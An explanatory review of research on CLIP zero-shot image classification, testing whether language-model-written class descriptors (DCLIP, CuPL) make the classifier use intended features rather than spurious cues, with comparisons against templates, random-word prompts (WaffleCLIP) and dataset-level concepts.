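# Do language-model class descriptors make CLIP zero-shot classifiers use the intended features?

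## What would it mean for a CLIP classifier to use the intended features?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. Given an image and a list of class names, it can assign the image to one of the classes without any labelled examples of them. In 2022 researchers began to add class descriptors, which are short visual phrases from a language model, to the class names, so that the text for a hen also mentions its beak. Accuracy rose on many datasets, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier now recognises hens by their beaks.

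### How CLIP picks a class

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare them directly. The image encoder comes in several architectures, or backbones, such as ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million images from the web with their captions. Training works on batches. For a batch of N images and N captions, the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and the training procedure adjusts the encoders so that each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the rest. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, write the probability that image *i* belongs with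 caption *j* as

$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, v_i^{\top} u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, v_i^{\top} u_k)}$$

where $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the image and caption embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sharpens the differences. Nothing in this objective singles out the object in the picture. The encoders can match "a mallard on the lake" to its photograph through the duck, through the lake or through both, and training favours whatever separates that photograph from the others in the batch.

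To build a zero-shot classifier, one writes a text $t_c$ for each class $c$, encodes it, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. (The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.) With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the rule for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big)$$

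To turn cosines into probabilities, the usual method multiplies each cosine by 100, exponentiates the result and divides by the sum over all classes. In an example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the ViT-B/32 model compares the project's own explanatory diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and returns probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. Cosines of 0.250, 0.195 and 0.192 would produce that output, because the scaled scores are then 25.0, 19.5 and 19.2, and the exponentials, relative to the largest, are 1, 0.0041 and 0.0030. (Only the gaps between the cosines follow from the published probabilities; the level of 0.250 is made up.) A difference of about 0.055 in cosine is therefore enough for near certainty. The probabilities also depend on which texts are in the list. If the list had included "a flowchart", the model might have chosen that label for the diagram.

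The image embedding does not depend on the class texts. Once the texts are fixed, the classifier is linear, and the text encoder supplies one weight vector per class. Rewriting the texts, with descriptors or anything else, changes those vectors but not the image encoder, so it cannot recover visual information that the image encoder has discarded.

"Zero-shot" means that the classifier had no supervised training on examples of the class, as a footnote in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) explains. The web images used to train CLIP may well still have included pictures of the class.

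### Templates

Web captions are seldom a single word, and single words are often ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, has classes for both the construction crane and the bird. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but the text encoder can't determine this from the word alone. Radford and colleagues therefore put class names into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name.

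They then wrote 80 templates by hand. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, reproduces some of them on its *zero shot metadata* documentation page: "a bad photo of a {c}", "a sculpture of a {c}", "graffiti of a {c}", "a {c} in a video game". For each class, the procedure encodes all 80 sentences and averages the embeddings into one vector, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before. The ensemble added another 3.5 points on ImageNet.

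Those 80 templates are the same for every class, so none of them contains a fact that would distinguish a hen from a duck. They still raised accuracy by several points. A classifier with descriptors also uses longer texts and more of them, so some or all of its accuracy gain could come from that rather than from the facts in the descriptors.

### Intended features and spurious cues

The phrase "intended features" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the toy example of a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new images with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it learned position instead of shape. People had assumed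 that shape was the right feature to use, but nothing in the training data specified this.

An intended feature is a visible property of the object that people want the classifier to rely on. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder", but the expectations are usually clear for everyday objects. For example, people expect a classifier to recognize a cow on a beach, so one that needs grass in the image has learned an unintended feature.

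A spurious cue is a property that correlates with a class in the data but doesn't define it. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier depends on such a cue. If nearly all the cows in the test images stand on grass, a grass detector and a cow detector will have about the same accuracy. Telling them apart requires images where the cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue, and two datasets have become standard for this.

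*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and natural lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

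The other dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to classify their hair as blond or dark. The spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, while *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) reports 22,880 images of blond women.

Each combination of class and cue forms a group, and each dataset has four. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. The table shows why researchers report it alongside average accuracy. The group shares come from the Waterbirds training set, but the accuracies are invented.

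| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 95% | 69.3 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 70% | 2.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 80% | 17.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 30% | 0.4 |
| All images, weighted | 100% | **90%** | 90.0 |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land could drop from 30% to zero and the average accuracy would barely change. Zhang and Ré measured something close to this pattern in a real classifier with a ResNet-50 backbone, which had 92.2% accuracy on average and 36.6% on the worst group.

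Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy for each group on the balanced test set, then average these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the skewed training set. With equal weights, the average in the table would be 69%. Papers that weight the groups differently can therefore report quite different averages for the same classifier, but worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights.

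Waterbirds images combine a bird and a background from separate photographs, so a large accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is good evidence that the classifier relies on the background. CelebA has no such control. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length or shade of blond, so an accuracy gap between them is harder to attribute to gender.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known labelling error in Waterbirds, in which three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. A classifier that gets these birds right is scored as wrong. Another problem is specific to zero-shot use, where the class name is part of the classifier. Some of the bias towards lakes may come from the label, because "waterbird" contains the word "water".

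### Where CLIP's spurious cues come from

Sagawa and colleagues designed the 95% skew to mislead networks trained on Waterbirds. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on that dataset, so, as Zhang and Ré remarked, it was not obvious that it would fail in the same way. If it does, it must have learned the cue from web captions.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, suggest how CLIP might come to link the names of water birds to water. Water looks more uniform than birds, which vary in species and pose, so if it often accompanies the names of water birds, it may be the steadier signal for those names. In support, they report that background patches on Waterbirds match the text "a photo of a bird" better than patches of the bird do, while on CelebA the face matches better than its surroundings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because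 the ordering follows largely from how they label the image segments, which are generated automatically. Where they expect a background cue, they label the segment that matches the text *less* well as "object", and for CelebA they give that label to the segment that matches better.

Other evidence does not have this problem. You et al. plotted the embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions and found that pretrained CLIP separated them more clearly by background than by type of bird. Their heat maps of a ResNet-50 backbone, which mark the image regions that influence the output, often highlight the background in the last layer. Plots and heat maps are suggestive at best, but a more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, measured how far the text "a photo of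 a waterbird" lies from each group of images in the embedding space of a ViT-L/14 model, adjusting for the group's spread. Landbirds on water were closer to the text than waterbirds on land, so for that model the background affected the distance more than the type of bird did.

### Three claims about descriptors

*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022), the paper that made descriptors popular, claims that they raise accuracy. It also claims that the classifier bases its decisions on the described attributes, so a person can see why it chose a class. Its third claim is that descriptors "encourage using the features we want to be used", which should reduce reliance on spurious cues. These claims could all be true, but each needs its own evidence.

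The effect of descriptors on accuracy is easy to measure by running the same backbone on the same test images with and without them. Crediting a gain to the *content* of the descriptors also requires a control with equally many texts, of similar length, that contain no visual facts about the class. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this sort of check more generally, testing whether a baseline that cannot be using the intended features does surprisingly well.

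To show that a classifier's decisions depend on the described attributes, one has to change the attributes and check whether the decisions change. One can swap the hen's beak for a trunk in the text, or paint over the beak in the image, and see whether the score falls and the predicted class changes. A high score for "hen, which has a beak" proves little by itself, since the word "hen" may account for all of it, so one can also remove the class name and test whether "has a beak" still picks out birds. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. Success at a task is weak evidence of the method used, even when the human method seems the only natural one.

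Measuring reliance on spurious cues requires a dataset like Waterbirds and more than worst-group accuracy. A classifier can become more accurate on waterbirds on land by answering "waterbird" more often, but this makes it less accurate on landbirds on water. If the classifier relies less on the background, the accuracy gap between land and water backgrounds should shrink within each class.

The table above shows how accuracy can mislead about which features a classifier uses. Suppose a new set of descriptors raises accuracy on landbirds on land from 95% to 98% and lowers it on waterbirds on land from 30% to 20%, with the other two groups unchanged. Average accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, even though the classifier now depends more on the background. This could happen even if every descriptor is accurate. "Often seen near water" is true of ducks, and a language model asked for useful features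 may well list it. Menon and Vondrick report "cash register" among the descriptors for a shoe store, which describes something that tends to be nearby.

That example also shows that depending on the described attributes is different from avoiding spurious cues. A classifier that follows the descriptor "near water" depends on what the text describes, and therefore relies more on the spurious cue. New wording may also happen to make the class vectors less aligned with the background, which narrows the gap between groups even if the classifier doesn't respond to beaks or webbed feet.

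## How does classification by description work, and what gains were first reported?

Menon and Vondrick call their method classification by description, and later papers call it DCLIP. It needs no training and changes only the class texts, which come from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020.

### From a class name to a score

For each class, the method asks GPT-3, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" The prompt also supplies the first words of the answer and ends with a hyphen, after which GPT-3 usually continues with a bulleted list that a program can split into separate descriptors. Including one or two sample lists in the prompt makes GPT-3 follow this format more reliably. The sample that Menon and Vondrick print, which GPT-3 generated, describes a lemur ("long tail", "clawed hands and feet"). They did not tune the question after their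 first run over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The resulting descriptors vary in how specific they are to their class. Menon and Vondrick's project page lists a "long, curved dorsal fin" for a killer whale and "stained glass windows" for a church, but it also lists "may have a logo or other design on it" for a buckle, which is true of many other objects.

The class name then goes back in. Each descriptor becomes a prompt of the form "{class} which has {descriptor}", or "which is", because many descriptors only make sense relative to a class. A "long tail" on a mouse is still shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is the average

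$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

where $D(c)$ is the list of descriptors for the class and $\phi(d,x)$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the prompt containing $d$. The class with the highest score wins. Because the score is an average, a long list gives a class no advantage, and a hen whose beak is out of view can still do well on its other descriptors.

The project page shows an example in which the classifier labels a photograph "breakfast burrito", with scores that are apparently cosines multiplied by 100. The seven descriptors score 32.2 (eggs), 31.8 (a flour tortilla), 31.5 (vegetables), 31.4 (salsa), 31.1 (hot sauce), 31.0 (meat) and 30.7 (cheese), which average 31.4. The next-highest classes are ceviche (28.2), cannoli (25.5) and bibimbap (23.2). The seven burrito scores fall within 1.5 points, and the lowest is higher than the score of any ceviche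 descriptor. This could mean that all seven ingredients are visible, or that the words "breakfast burrito", which the method puts into all seven prompts, account for most of each score.

### Why descriptors should help

Menon and Vondrick's first reason for using descriptors is control. If people know which features should decide the class, they can write them down and have CLIP check for them. GPT-3 reduces the work of writing them. It has never seen a hen, but people who have seen hens wrote much of the text it learned from. In tests with the OPT family of language models, descriptors from smaller models could lower accuracy, and gains appeared only above a certain model size.

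The other reason is that people can read and edit the classifier. Heat maps and similar tools explain a decision after the fact, and may not reflect how the model reached it. DCLIP decides by adding up descriptor scores, so Menon and Vondrick call it "explainable by construction". They say one can know that an image got the label "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail". A person who dislikes a criterion can rewrite it, as Menon and Vondrick did with the tuxedo in GPT-3's description of a wedding.

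The arithmetic is as transparent as claimed, but, as in the burrito example, it doesn't show whether a score comes from the descriptor or the class name.

### What goes wrong in the lists

GPT-3 writes the descriptors from the class name alone, and Menon and Vondrick found several kinds of error in them. The list for jackfruit includes its smell and taste, which a photograph can't show. ImageNet's "Vespa" is a scooter, but GPT-3 describes a wasp, the word's meaning in Italian. Using the name "Vespa scooter" avoids this error. The list for hair spray repeats a descriptor word for word.

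*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which later replaced descriptors with random words, gives more examples. In a dataset of aircraft, the list for the Tornado describes a funnel-shaped cloud, and the list for the A300 describes a camera with "a mode dial". In a dataset of food, the list for Peking duck includes "webbed feet".

CLIP adds its own errors when it matches descriptors to images. Menon and Vondrick retrieved the ten images that best fit "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", and two of them showed Chow Chows. These dogs have fur of that colour, but they suspect that the name also plays a part, since the Chinese name for the breed includes the word for lion. For the prompt "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat", CLIP gives high scores to stock photos of jaguars, especially those with the word "stock" printed on them, for reasons unrelated to the animal's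 build.

### The first results

Menon and Vondrick compared descriptors with bare class names on eight datasets and four backbones. The last column of the table gives results for ViT-L/14 with larger input images.

| Dataset | Accuracy with ViT-B/32, names → descriptors | Gain, ViT-B/32 | Gain, ViT-B/16 | Gain, ViT-L/14 | Gain, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.5 → 63.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
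| ImageNetV2 (a newer test set for the same classes) | 51.9 → 55.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.0 → 52.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.8 → 48.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 37.4 → 39.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Food101 | 79.3 → 83.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 79.9 → 83.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Describable Textures | 41.4 → 44.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

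All 32 differences are positive, which is impressive for a method that needs no training. The gains on CUB are among the smallest, even though bird species differ in markings that are easy to describe. The largest gain, 7.2 points for ViT-L/14 on EuroSAT, is due in large part to a weak baseline. With bare class names, ViT-L/14 scores 41.5%, the lowest of the four backbones, while with descriptors all four score between 48.7% and 48.9%.

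According to an appendix, averaging the descriptor scores beats taking the highest one by 1.3 to 2.0 points on ImageNet. But the column of highest-score results is identical to one elsewhere in the appendix for definitions from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

### The gain depends on the baseline

CLIP users rarely give it bare class names, and a template such as "A photo of a {label}." already improves accuracy. The more relevant comparison is therefore between a template with descriptors and the same template without them. Roth and colleagues made this comparison, using "A photo of a {class}." as the baseline and also starting their descriptor prompts with "A photo of". They point out that Menon and Vondrick's prompts omitted "A photo of".

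Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, reran the comparison with bare class names on a ResNet-50 backbone. The table collects the ImageNet results.

| Backbone | Wording on both sides | Without descriptors | With descriptors | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Class name only | 58.46 | 62.97 | 4.51 | Menon and Vondrick |
| ViT-B/32 | "A photo of a" | 62.01 | 63.12 | 1.11 | Roth and colleagues |
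| ViT-B/32 | 80 templates | 63.37 | 63.76 | 0.39 | Menon and Vondrick |
| ViT-L/14 | Class name only | 71.58 | 75.00 | 3.42 | Menon and Vondrick |
| ViT-L/14 | "A photo of a" | 73.37 | 75.26 | 1.89 | Roth and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14 | 80 templates | 75.52 | 75.96 | 0.44 | Menon and Vondrick |
| ResNet-50 | Class name only | 55.31 | 59.47 | 4.16 | Gare and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | "A photo of a" | 58.16 | 59.66 | 1.50 | Roth and colleagues |

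With ViT-B/32, when prompts include "A photo of a", the baseline is 3.55 points higher but the descriptor result is only 0.15 points higher, so the gain from descriptors is three quarters smaller. When both methods use all 80 hand-written templates, a comparison in Menon and Vondrick's appendix, less than a tenth of the original gain remains. The papers may differ in other details, such as the exact class names, but Menon and Vondrick's own two rows for each backbone show the same trend.

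The most likely explanation is that templates and descriptors have partly the same effect, so descriptors add little to a classifier that already uses a template.

The average gain over all eight datasets with ViT-B/32 is also smaller in Roth and colleagues' results, at 1.2 points compared with 3.4 in Menon and Vondrick's. On Food101 the gain falls from 4.3 points to 0.2, but on CUB it rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Roth and colleagues also tried a dataset of car models, where descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%. They suspect that GPT-3 gives related car models, such as two BMWs, the same generic description, which makes their prompts harder to tell apart.

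EuroSAT is the most extreme case. For ViT-L/14, Menon and Vondrick report 48.7% with descriptors, and Roth and colleagues report 56.0% with only "A photo of a". *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% with templates written for satellite images, such as "an overhead image of a {class}". Here too the papers may word the class names differently, which could matter a lot with labels as vague as "Industrial". Still, since wording alone can change accuracy this much, a gain of seven points over bare names is poor evidence that GPT-3 accurately describes how land looks from above. Baltzi and colleagues tested 17 models on 12 satellite datasets, and descriptions from language models did worse than the templates in most combinations of model and dataset.

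Menon and Vondrick also claim gains "across distribution shifts", meaning on images unlike the usual ones, but ImageNetV2 is a mild shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, Gare and colleagues found that descriptors lowered accuracy even compared with bare class names, from 58.1% to 57.3%. Roth and colleagues found a similar drop with their template. Gare and colleagues attribute the problem to GPT-3 writing descriptors without access to the images. For example, it describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing. The concern is reasonable, but in their own results descriptors raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.6% to 33.8%, so descriptors that don't fit the images evidently don't always reduce overall accuracy.

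### Two things CLIP had never seen

The baseline problem does not affect one of Menon and Vondrick's experiments. They chose the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. Both became famous after CLIP's training, which they date to February 2021. They report adding five images of each to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, then checking how many of the added images appeared among the ten best matches. Searching with descriptors found all of them. Searching with the names alone found no Wordle images, since CLIP matched "Wordle game" to keyboards, and only one picture of the *Ever Given*, which had the ship's name written on the hull.

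The reported numbers are not quite consistent. Menon and Vondrick give the recall for the *Ever Given* as 10%, but one image out of five would be 20%, and they also mention nine other ships that CLIP missed. There may have been ten images of the ship. Either way, the test covers two subjects and at most about two dozen pictures.

The Ever Given example is better evidence for the content of descriptors than the accuracy table, because the descriptors seem to have worked here without help from the class name. But the example is unusually favourable to descriptors. CLIP could have learned almost nothing about what the ship looks like from the words "Ever Given", so nearly any accurate description should work better than the name. CLIP's training data pairs the word "hen" with many images of hens, so a description that lists beaks and feathers can add much less.

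### CuPL: whole sentences instead of lists

At about the same time, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) developed CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models) in *What does a platypus look like?*. GPT-3 writes whole sentences, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a ducks bill", which replace the templates. For ImageNet, they wrote five questions and collected ten answers to each, using a setting that makes the answers vary. The classifier averages the embeddings of the 50 sentences into one vector per class. Unlike DCLIP, it doesn't give a separate score for each feature.

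Pratt and colleagues used a stricter baseline, OpenAI's hand-written templates for each dataset. With a ViT-L/14 backbone, their method, CuPL, beat the templates on all 15 datasets and raised average accuracy from 73.4% to 74.8%. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on cars to 6.5 on textures. A simpler version, which used the same three questions for every dataset, averaged 74.2% and scored below the templates on cars and satellite images.

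They also write that Menon and Vondrick's method scores lower than hand-written templates on ImageNet, 75.0% against 75.5%. This compares descriptors without any template to an ensemble of 80 templates. When both methods use the templates, descriptors score slightly higher, as the table above shows.

An appendix to *What does a platypus look like?* makes it possible to compare different texts on ImageNet with the same backbone:

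| Texts for each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sentence of the Wikipedia article | 68.20 |
| WordNet definition | 73.44 |
| "a photo of a {class}" | 73.46 |
| One GPT-3 sentence | 74.24 |
| Ten GPT-3 sentences, from one question | 75.71 |
| 80 hand-written templates | 75.54 |
| 50 GPT-3 sentences, from five questions | 76.69 |

A single GPT-3 sentence beats a single template by 0.8 points. Averaging over prompts can't explain that difference, so the sentence itself helps, through its facts or perhaps its style. Facts alone are not enough, since a correct definition does no better than "a photo of a" and an encyclopedia sentence does much worse. Using ten GPT-3 sentences instead of one adds another 1.5 points, but that gain could come from the extra facts, from averaging over more prompts, or from both.

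Menon and Vondrick predicted that their method would keep improving as language models did. For CuPL, this has been only partly true. Its ImageNet accuracy was 75.6% with sentences from GPT-J, a small open model, 76.1% with ChatGPT and 76.7% with the older GPT-3. *microCLIP* (2025), a method for adapting CLIP with unlabelled images, reports higher average accuracy with descriptions from GPT-4o than from GPT-3, though its developers also gave GPT-4o new instructions.

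CuPL improves ImageNet accuracy by only about one point over the templates, but the two methods disagree on 11.5% of the images. CuPL alone is right on 4.5% of all images, the templates alone on 3.3%, and both are wrong on the other 3.7%. Changes within individual classes can be much larger. Accuracy on "mushroom" rises by about 40 points, while "agaric", a kind of mushroom, has one of the largest losses. "Canoe" loses the most. One of its sentences mentions a paddle, which is a separate ImageNet class and often appears in the same picture. Part of the sentences' effect is therefore to shift images between neighbouring labels.

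Pratt and colleagues offer evidence that the sentences direct CLIP to the parts they mention. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs, to measure how much each region of an image contributes to the probability of the correct class. The sentences for the Schipperke, a small black dog, mention its upright tail ten times. In a photograph that CLIP mistakes for a similar breed when using the templates, the tail contributes strongly under CuPL but not under the templates. In images with outlined body parts, they found that the parts mentioned more often in the sentences gain more importance under CuPL.

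This comes closer to testing whether CLIP uses the intended features than any accuracy figure does, but the comparison is with templates that mention no body parts. Testing sentences that emphasize the wrong part, such as the Schipperke's ears, would show whether the image regions that matter to CLIP change with the text, or whether any better prompt makes it use the regions that distinguish the two breeds.

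## Do random words and characters give the same gains?

Roth and colleagues kept the form of the prompts but removed the facts about the class, to separate the effect of those facts from the effect of having more and longer prompts. They first tried GPT-3 descriptors unrelated to the class, then random text.

### The same descriptors for every class

For each dataset, Roth and colleagues pooled all the GPT-3 descriptors, randomly drew as many as DCLIP uses per class on average, and gave the same ones to every class. On ImageNet, this could add "stained glass windows" to the prompts for the hen and the killer whale as well as the church. Like the hand-written templates, these shared descriptors contain no facts that separate one class from another.

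With a ViT-B/32 backbone, average accuracy over the eight datasets was 57.34% with "A photo of a {class}.", 58.56% with DCLIP and 58.16% with the shared descriptors. The shared descriptors therefore gave two thirds of DCLIP's gain without any class-specific information. Doubling the number of shared descriptors raised the average to 58.29%.

EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, accounts for all of the remaining difference. The shared descriptors scored 39.7% there, compared with 43.3% for DCLIP and 40.8% for the plain template. On the other seven datasets, the shared descriptors averaged 60.8% and DCLIP averaged 60.7%. The EuroSAT result varied by about 2.7 points in either direction between draws, so it is weak evidence that GPT-3's descriptions of land help CLIP.

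### WaffleCLIP

The next experiment removed the language model. Roth and colleagues called this method WaffleCLIP, and its prompts have the form "A photo of a {class}, which has {random sequence}." Half of the sequences are random words, such as "foot loud", and half are random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m".

The average length of a dataset's class names determines the length of the sequences, so there is no length setting to tune. If the names average two words of four characters each, the program draws two groups of four characters. Every class gets the same sequences, 30 by default, and the classifier averages the similarity scores as DCLIP does. Roth and colleagues repeated each test with seven random draws.

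WaffleCLIP averaged 58.57% with ViT-B/32, which is 0.01 points above DCLIP. The table adds Roth and colleagues' results for two other backbones.

| Texts for each class (average of eight datasets) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}." | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| DCLIP | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| Shared GPT-3 descriptors | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| Twice as many shared descriptors | 58.29 | 69.18 | 55.02 |
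| WaffleCLIP | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| Random words only | 58.18 | 68.73 | 55.24 |
| Random characters only | 58.59 | 68.02 | 53.79 |

WaffleCLIP's gain nearly equals DCLIP's only with ViT-B/32. It is about 90% of DCLIP's gain with ViT-L/14 and 75% with ResNet-50. But on ImageNet alone, WaffleCLIP scores slightly higher than DCLIP with all three backbones.

The type of random text also matters. With ResNet-50, random words beat random characters by 1.45 points, more than twice the difference between DCLIP and WaffleCLIP. Random words alone also beat DCLIP on that backbone. Roth and colleagues chose a mixture of words and characters as their default because they considered it the most consistent, although words alone have a slightly higher average over the three backbones.

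The number of sequences matters less. A single pair, with one sequence of random words and one of random characters, improves on the plain template. Results become competitive with DCLIP somewhere between 4 and 15 pairs, and doubling the default of 15 changes little.

### Differences between datasets

The average hides larger differences between datasets. The next table covers the original eight datasets and three that Roth and colleagues added, all with ViT-B/32. Its last column gives results for 30 templates drawn at random from OpenAI's 80 hand-written ones.

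| Dataset | "A photo of a" | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP | 30 hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 63.31 | 62.79 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.71 | 55.82 | 55.92 | 55.49 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.38 | 51.46 |
| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 43.29 | 44.31 | 45.76 |
| Places365 | 39.12 | 40.47 | 40.56 | 40.58 |
| Food101 | 82.59 | 82.79 | 83.25 | 82.67 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 86.54 | 85.70 | 83.26 |
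| Describable Textures | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.16 | 42.53 |
| Flowers102 | 62.89 | 64.01 | 66.27 | 63.30 |
| Aircraft | 24.99 | 26.94 | 25.66 | 25.14 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.54 | 57.08 | 58.91 | 58.38 |
| **Average** | **55.01** | **56.05** | **56.31** | **55.58** |

The texture dataset is the best case for GPT-3's descriptors. DCLIP beats WaffleCLIP on it with every backbone, by 0.8 points with ViT-B/32, 1.8 with ResNet-50 and 2.7 with ViT-L/14. With ViT-L/14, accuracy rises from 52.9% for the plain template to 53.9% for random strings, 55.2% for shared descriptors and 56.6% for each class's own descriptors. The last three figures should be about equal if only the number of prompts mattered. The class names in this dataset are adjectives such as "frilly" and "scaly", so a phrase describing how the texture looks may add more than a description would for a class such as "hen".

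Descriptors also do 1.3 points better than random strings on aircraft, even though some of GPT-3's lists for that dataset describe a camera and a storm. On flowers and cars, they do about two points worse.

Random strings aren't harmless either. On Oxford Pets with ViT-L/14, they lower accuracy from 93.3% to 92.0%, while DCLIP raises it to 93.9%.

WaffleCLIP's random text scores higher than the 30 templates on nine of the eleven datasets (Roth and colleagues count eight), and its average gain over the plain template is more than twice theirs. This is surprising because people wrote the templates for this purpose, although some, such as "A tattoo of a {class}.", describe few of the test images. But the full set of 80 templates is level with WaffleCLIP on ImageNet, where Menon and Vondrick reported 63.37% for the same backbone.

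### Images unlike the usual photographs

Roth and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are hard to classify).

| Dataset | "A photo of a" | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 65.97 | 65.12 | 67.31 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.73 | 41.09 | 42.00 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.63 | 29.19 | 31.52 |

DCLIP lowers accuracy on two of the three datasets, while WaffleCLIP gains 1.3 to 1.9 points on all three. This counts against the idea that descriptors make CLIP rely on class-defining features, which would hold up when image style changes. Still, WaffleCLIP's gains don't show that it uses the intended features, because its strings don't mention any.

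### Broad concepts: text whose meaning helps

Roth and colleagues found that meaning is more useful in text placed *before* the class name. The results so far might suggest that CLIP ignores the meaning of text after it. They asked GPT-3 what the class names in a dataset have in common and put the answer, which they call a high-level concept, into the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a {class}." The concept doesn't describe individual classes, so it can't help by listing their features, but it can indicate that "boxer" in a dataset of pets means the dog.

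The method discards answers that are too general, such as "object", and so leaves out the concept on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and the texture dataset. On the other five of the original eight datasets, a single prompt with the concept raised accuracy with ViT-B/32. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, which has vague labels, where adding the concept "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. The average over all eight datasets rose from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than with DCLIP or WaffleCLIP, without averaging over prompts. With the other two backbones, the single prompt with a concept improved on the plain template but not on DCLIP.

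To check that the meaning of the concept mattered, Roth and colleagues swapped the concepts between datasets. Each dataset's own concept is in bold.

| Dataset | No concept | "bird" | "land use" | "place" | "food" | "breed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 51.28 | **52.23** | 52.62 | 51.47 | 52.47 | 51.50 |
| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 41.89 | **48.86** | 40.61 | 47.81 | 44.19 |
| Places365 | 39.12 | 37.65 | 38.71 | **39.31** | 38.12 | 37.28 |
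| Food101 | 82.59 | 79.86 | 81.98 | 83.35 | **84.66** | 79.41 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 83.65 | 82.42 | 79.91 | 83.54 | **86.73** |

Oxford Pets gives the clearest result. The right concept raises accuracy by 1.7 points, and each wrong concept lowers it by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The Food101 result is nearly as clear. The meaning of the added word matters on these two datasets, and a natural explanation is that the word helps resolve ambiguous class names.

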